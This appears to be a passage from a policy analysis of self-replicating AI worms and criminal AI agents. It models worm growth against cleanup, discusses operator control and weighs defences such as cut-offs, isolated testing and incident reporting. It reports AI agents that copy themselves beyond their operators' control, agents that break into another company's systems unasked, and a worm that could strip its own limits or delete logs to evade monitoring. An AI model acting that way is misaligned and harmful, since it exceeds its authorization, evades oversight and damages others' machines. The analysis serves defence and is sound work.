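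Zhou and Freeman warn that an AI worm on cheap devices would have no central point to shut off. That is true of copies that run the model on their own device or a group of nearby devices. But Zhou and Freeman also mention that a worm might download its weights from a public site instead of carrying them, and that site could then block infected devices. The Toronto worm's copies reserved targets through a coordination service and shared stolen passwords in a common store. Defenders who took over such a service might obtain a list of infected machines, as they do with a sinkhole. A criminal could avoid this by leaving out these features, but the worm would be slower.

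Arrests would not directly affect such a worm. Even against ordinary botnets, they often work only temporarily. In 2021, police from eight countries seized servers and made arrests over Emotet, a botnet that had infected computers worldwide, but it was spreading again within a year.

### Growth against cleaning

If an AI worm has no central point, its fate depends on how quickly people remove it. Zhou and Freeman expect such a worm to take days to double. Suppose it takes three days without any cleaning, so that

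b = ln 2/3 ≈ 0.23 a day

Suppose also that it starts with 1,000 copies and that 1.8 million devices are vulnerable, which is the estimated size of Kimwolf. The cleaning rates in this example are assumptions, because nobody has had to clean up such a worm.

If cleaning alone would halve the number of infections every two days, c is ln 2/2, or 0.35 a day. This is larger than b, so the worm dies out, with the number of copies halving every six days. If cleaning alone would halve infections only every six days, c is 0.12 a day and the worm wins. It initially doubles every six days and eventually levels off at

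N(1 − c/b) = 1.8 million × (1 − 0.5) = 900,000 devices

The last column of the table uses Conficker's cleaning rate in 2009, when an infection lasted about 100 days on average. At that rate, cleaning alone would halve the number of infections every 69 days.

| | Halved every 2 days (assumed) | Halved every 6 days (assumed) | Halved every 69 days (as with Conficker) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
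| After 30 days | 31 | 31,000 | 530,000 |
| After 60 days | 1 | 480,000 | 1.7 million |

The threshold is three days, the worm's doubling time. Delay also matters. If nobody cleaned anything for the first 30 days, the worm would grow to about 650,000 copies, and even at the faster cleaning rate it would then take another 51 days to bring it back to 1,000.

Conficker suggests that halving every two days is unrealistic if owners have to act themselves, even when national programmes warn them. But when code editors automatically installed a clean version of an infected add-on, Shai-Hulud's flow of stolen data almost stopped within five days, which is faster than that rate. For cheap TV boxes, the outcome would therefore depend largely on whether the manufacturer or the internet provider could act without waiting for the owner, but many of these boxes have no manufacturer that issues updates.

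The example treats b and N as fixed, which suits a conventional worm better than an AI worm. A model that learned to use newly published flaws could add devices to N during the outbreak. However, the Toronto worm did not double at regular intervals even in a network full of weaknesses, so three days may be too fast for real devices.

### Whether criminals would build in control

The main objection to this argument is that criminals who want money also want control, and will take the trouble to build it in. For example, Conficker's operators signed their updates, TeamPCP encrypted the data it stole, and JadePuffer moved file encryption into a fixed program within weeks of losing a key. On this view, careless operators will earn little and leave the business, and those who remain will keep their agents under control.

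The cases support the objection for command and income, which these operators protected. The operators showed much less interest in limiting their malware's spread or being able to stop it, with some exceptions. Conficker's version E removed itself on a set date, and the developer of EternalRocks shut that worm down when the press noticed it. But Code Red's stopping date failed on machines whose clocks were wrong, and imitators can delete any limit they find in published code, as one group did with part of Mirai's list of forbidden addresses.

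A criminal's ability to contain an agent also depends on where it runs. The Toronto team placed the limits on its worm in host computers that the team owned, out of the worm's reach. A criminal can do the same if his agent attacks from his own server, for example with a firewall that the agent can't control and that blocks connections to anyone but the chosen victim. He can't do this for a worm, because each new copy runs on someone else's machine, often with full control of it. Any expiry date or limit on copying would have to be part of the worm itself, where the model could remove it.

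The objection is therefore a fairly strong reason to doubt that ordinary criminal agents will escape their operators' control, but a weak reason to doubt that an AI worm would.

Nicolas Papernot, who led the Toronto study, stresses in an AFP interview published by eNCA that a person still has to launch the agent, even if it can then copy itself. This corrects accounts in which AI systems turn to crime by themselves. It means there is someone to deter, trace and arrest, and it fits every criminal case of 2026 in which the operator's role is known.

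But a person also launched the Morris worm, and a few hours later he could not control it. Papernot's point is about how an attack begins, and the argument from botnets is about what happens afterwards, so both can be right. OpenAI's test agents are a harder case because people launched them, but nobody launched an attack on Hugging Face. If a criminal's agent chose a victim in the same way, a court would have to decide whether the criminal had intended that break-in. Morris's conviction is only a partial guide, because he had written his worm to break into other people's machines.

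### Cutting agents off

Earlier cases best support the proposals that let companies cut an agent off. *Personality self-replicators* recommends that three kinds of company prepare to do this. Hosting companies would look for servers that make frequent calls to AI models and check them for signs of danger. AI companies would learn to recognize requests from self-replicating agents and plan how to block them. Financial firms would look for agents among their customers and decide when to demand proof of identity.

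The npm removals and the Latin American provider that blocked command servers are some evidence that cut-offs work. But criminal agents are hard to tell from legitimate ones, because an ordinary business application may also run on a rented server and call a model all day. The post acknowledges this problem and offers no solution. It also argues for acting before the agents have spread and changed, which the example of a 30-day delay supports.

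The AI agents criminals are known to have used so far attacked from outside and did not carry a model with them, so safeguards at AI companies can stop or slow them if they use a company's model. Guan and colleagues call such controls irrelevant to the threat of AI worms, however well the controls work. That is right for their worm but too strong as a general conclusion.

Halstead and Righetti asked their survey respondents about two policies for models that can write elite exploits. One would keep the models on company servers with safeguards. The other would give trusted defenders unrestricted access for four months before anyone could download the model. The median expert and the median forecaster thought that each policy would reduce the risk from worms compared with immediate open release, but respondents disagreed widely about how much. Several doubted that four months would be enough.

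The history of patching supports their doubts, since many computers still lacked the patches against Conficker and WannaCry months after Microsoft released them. A head start would probably help most with software that updates automatically and least with the cheap devices that Mirai and Kimwolf infected.

### Testing and reporting

Papernot recommends that developers first test AI models without an internet connection. He also wants a legal duty to report security incidents and an international body to set standards for training and containing models.

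OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face is direct evidence for isolated testing, because agents without internet access could not have attacked another company online. The Toronto experiments show that strict isolation is practical, since the worm never escaped. Guan and colleagues want independent reviewers to check containment plans separately from the research, with minimum requirements for isolation, monitoring and a kill switch. These measures would reduce accidents at laboratories and AI companies, but they would not stop a criminal who downloads a finished model.

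There is less direct evidence that mandatory reporting would help, but the gaps in the present record are a good argument for it. Almost everything known about JadePuffer comes from one security company, and OpenAI set the period that outside investigators mainly studied. Papernot says researchers learn only what AI developers choose to release, which delays work on countermeasures. For criminal agents, a reporting duty on AI developers would cover only part of the problem, because victims, hosting companies and security firms would often know more, and a developer may never learn that someone has used its open-weight model in an attack.

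Halstead and Righetti note that California and New York already require the largest AI developers to publish and follow frameworks for managing catastrophic risks, and that the EU requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to test for such risks and reduce them. These laws can affect which capabilities companies release and with what safeguards.

Of the proposals, an international standards body has the least evidence behind it. Companies and registries from many countries cooperated against one worm in the Conficker Working Group, but the group formed during an emergency and had a narrow task. Agreeing on how everyone should train and contain AI models would be much harder.

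### Defending networks

Guan and colleagues expect two ordinary security measures to slow an AI worm. The first is to divide a network so that each machine can reach only the machines it needs. The second is to check every request for access, even from inside the network, so that a stolen password gives access to less. NotPetya spread through company networks with stolen passwords, which supports both measures. Guan's team did not test either one, and every machine in its test network could reach every other.

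The worm needed about five days to take over half of that network, so a company that monitored its machines would have had time to react. It also left recognizable traces, such as unusual network connections and new login keys on infected machines. Michael Agee of Trinity Washington University told Live Science that even basic monitoring could flag some of its behaviour. But a criminal, unlike the Toronto team, could tell the model to hide by deleting logs or imitating normal traffic.

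A more ambitious idea is to send defensive agents after hostile ones. In *Import AI 467*, an issue of his newsletter on AI research, Jack Clark suggests that people may need to release agents onto the internet that work like white blood cells. Earlier attempts with ordinary programs (Welchia, Hajime and BrickerBot) went badly or achieved little. Unlike those programs, an AI agent could examine a machine before acting, but it might make a mistake that its operator could not predict. It would also need permission to enter the machine, which in the PlugX clean-up required separate legal decisions in each country.

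Guan and colleagues propose a safer version, where an organization uses an agent like theirs to find and fix weaknesses in its own network. The organization can give permission, keep backups, and set limits that the agent can't change. Because the organization owns the machines, it can also stop the agent if something goes wrong.
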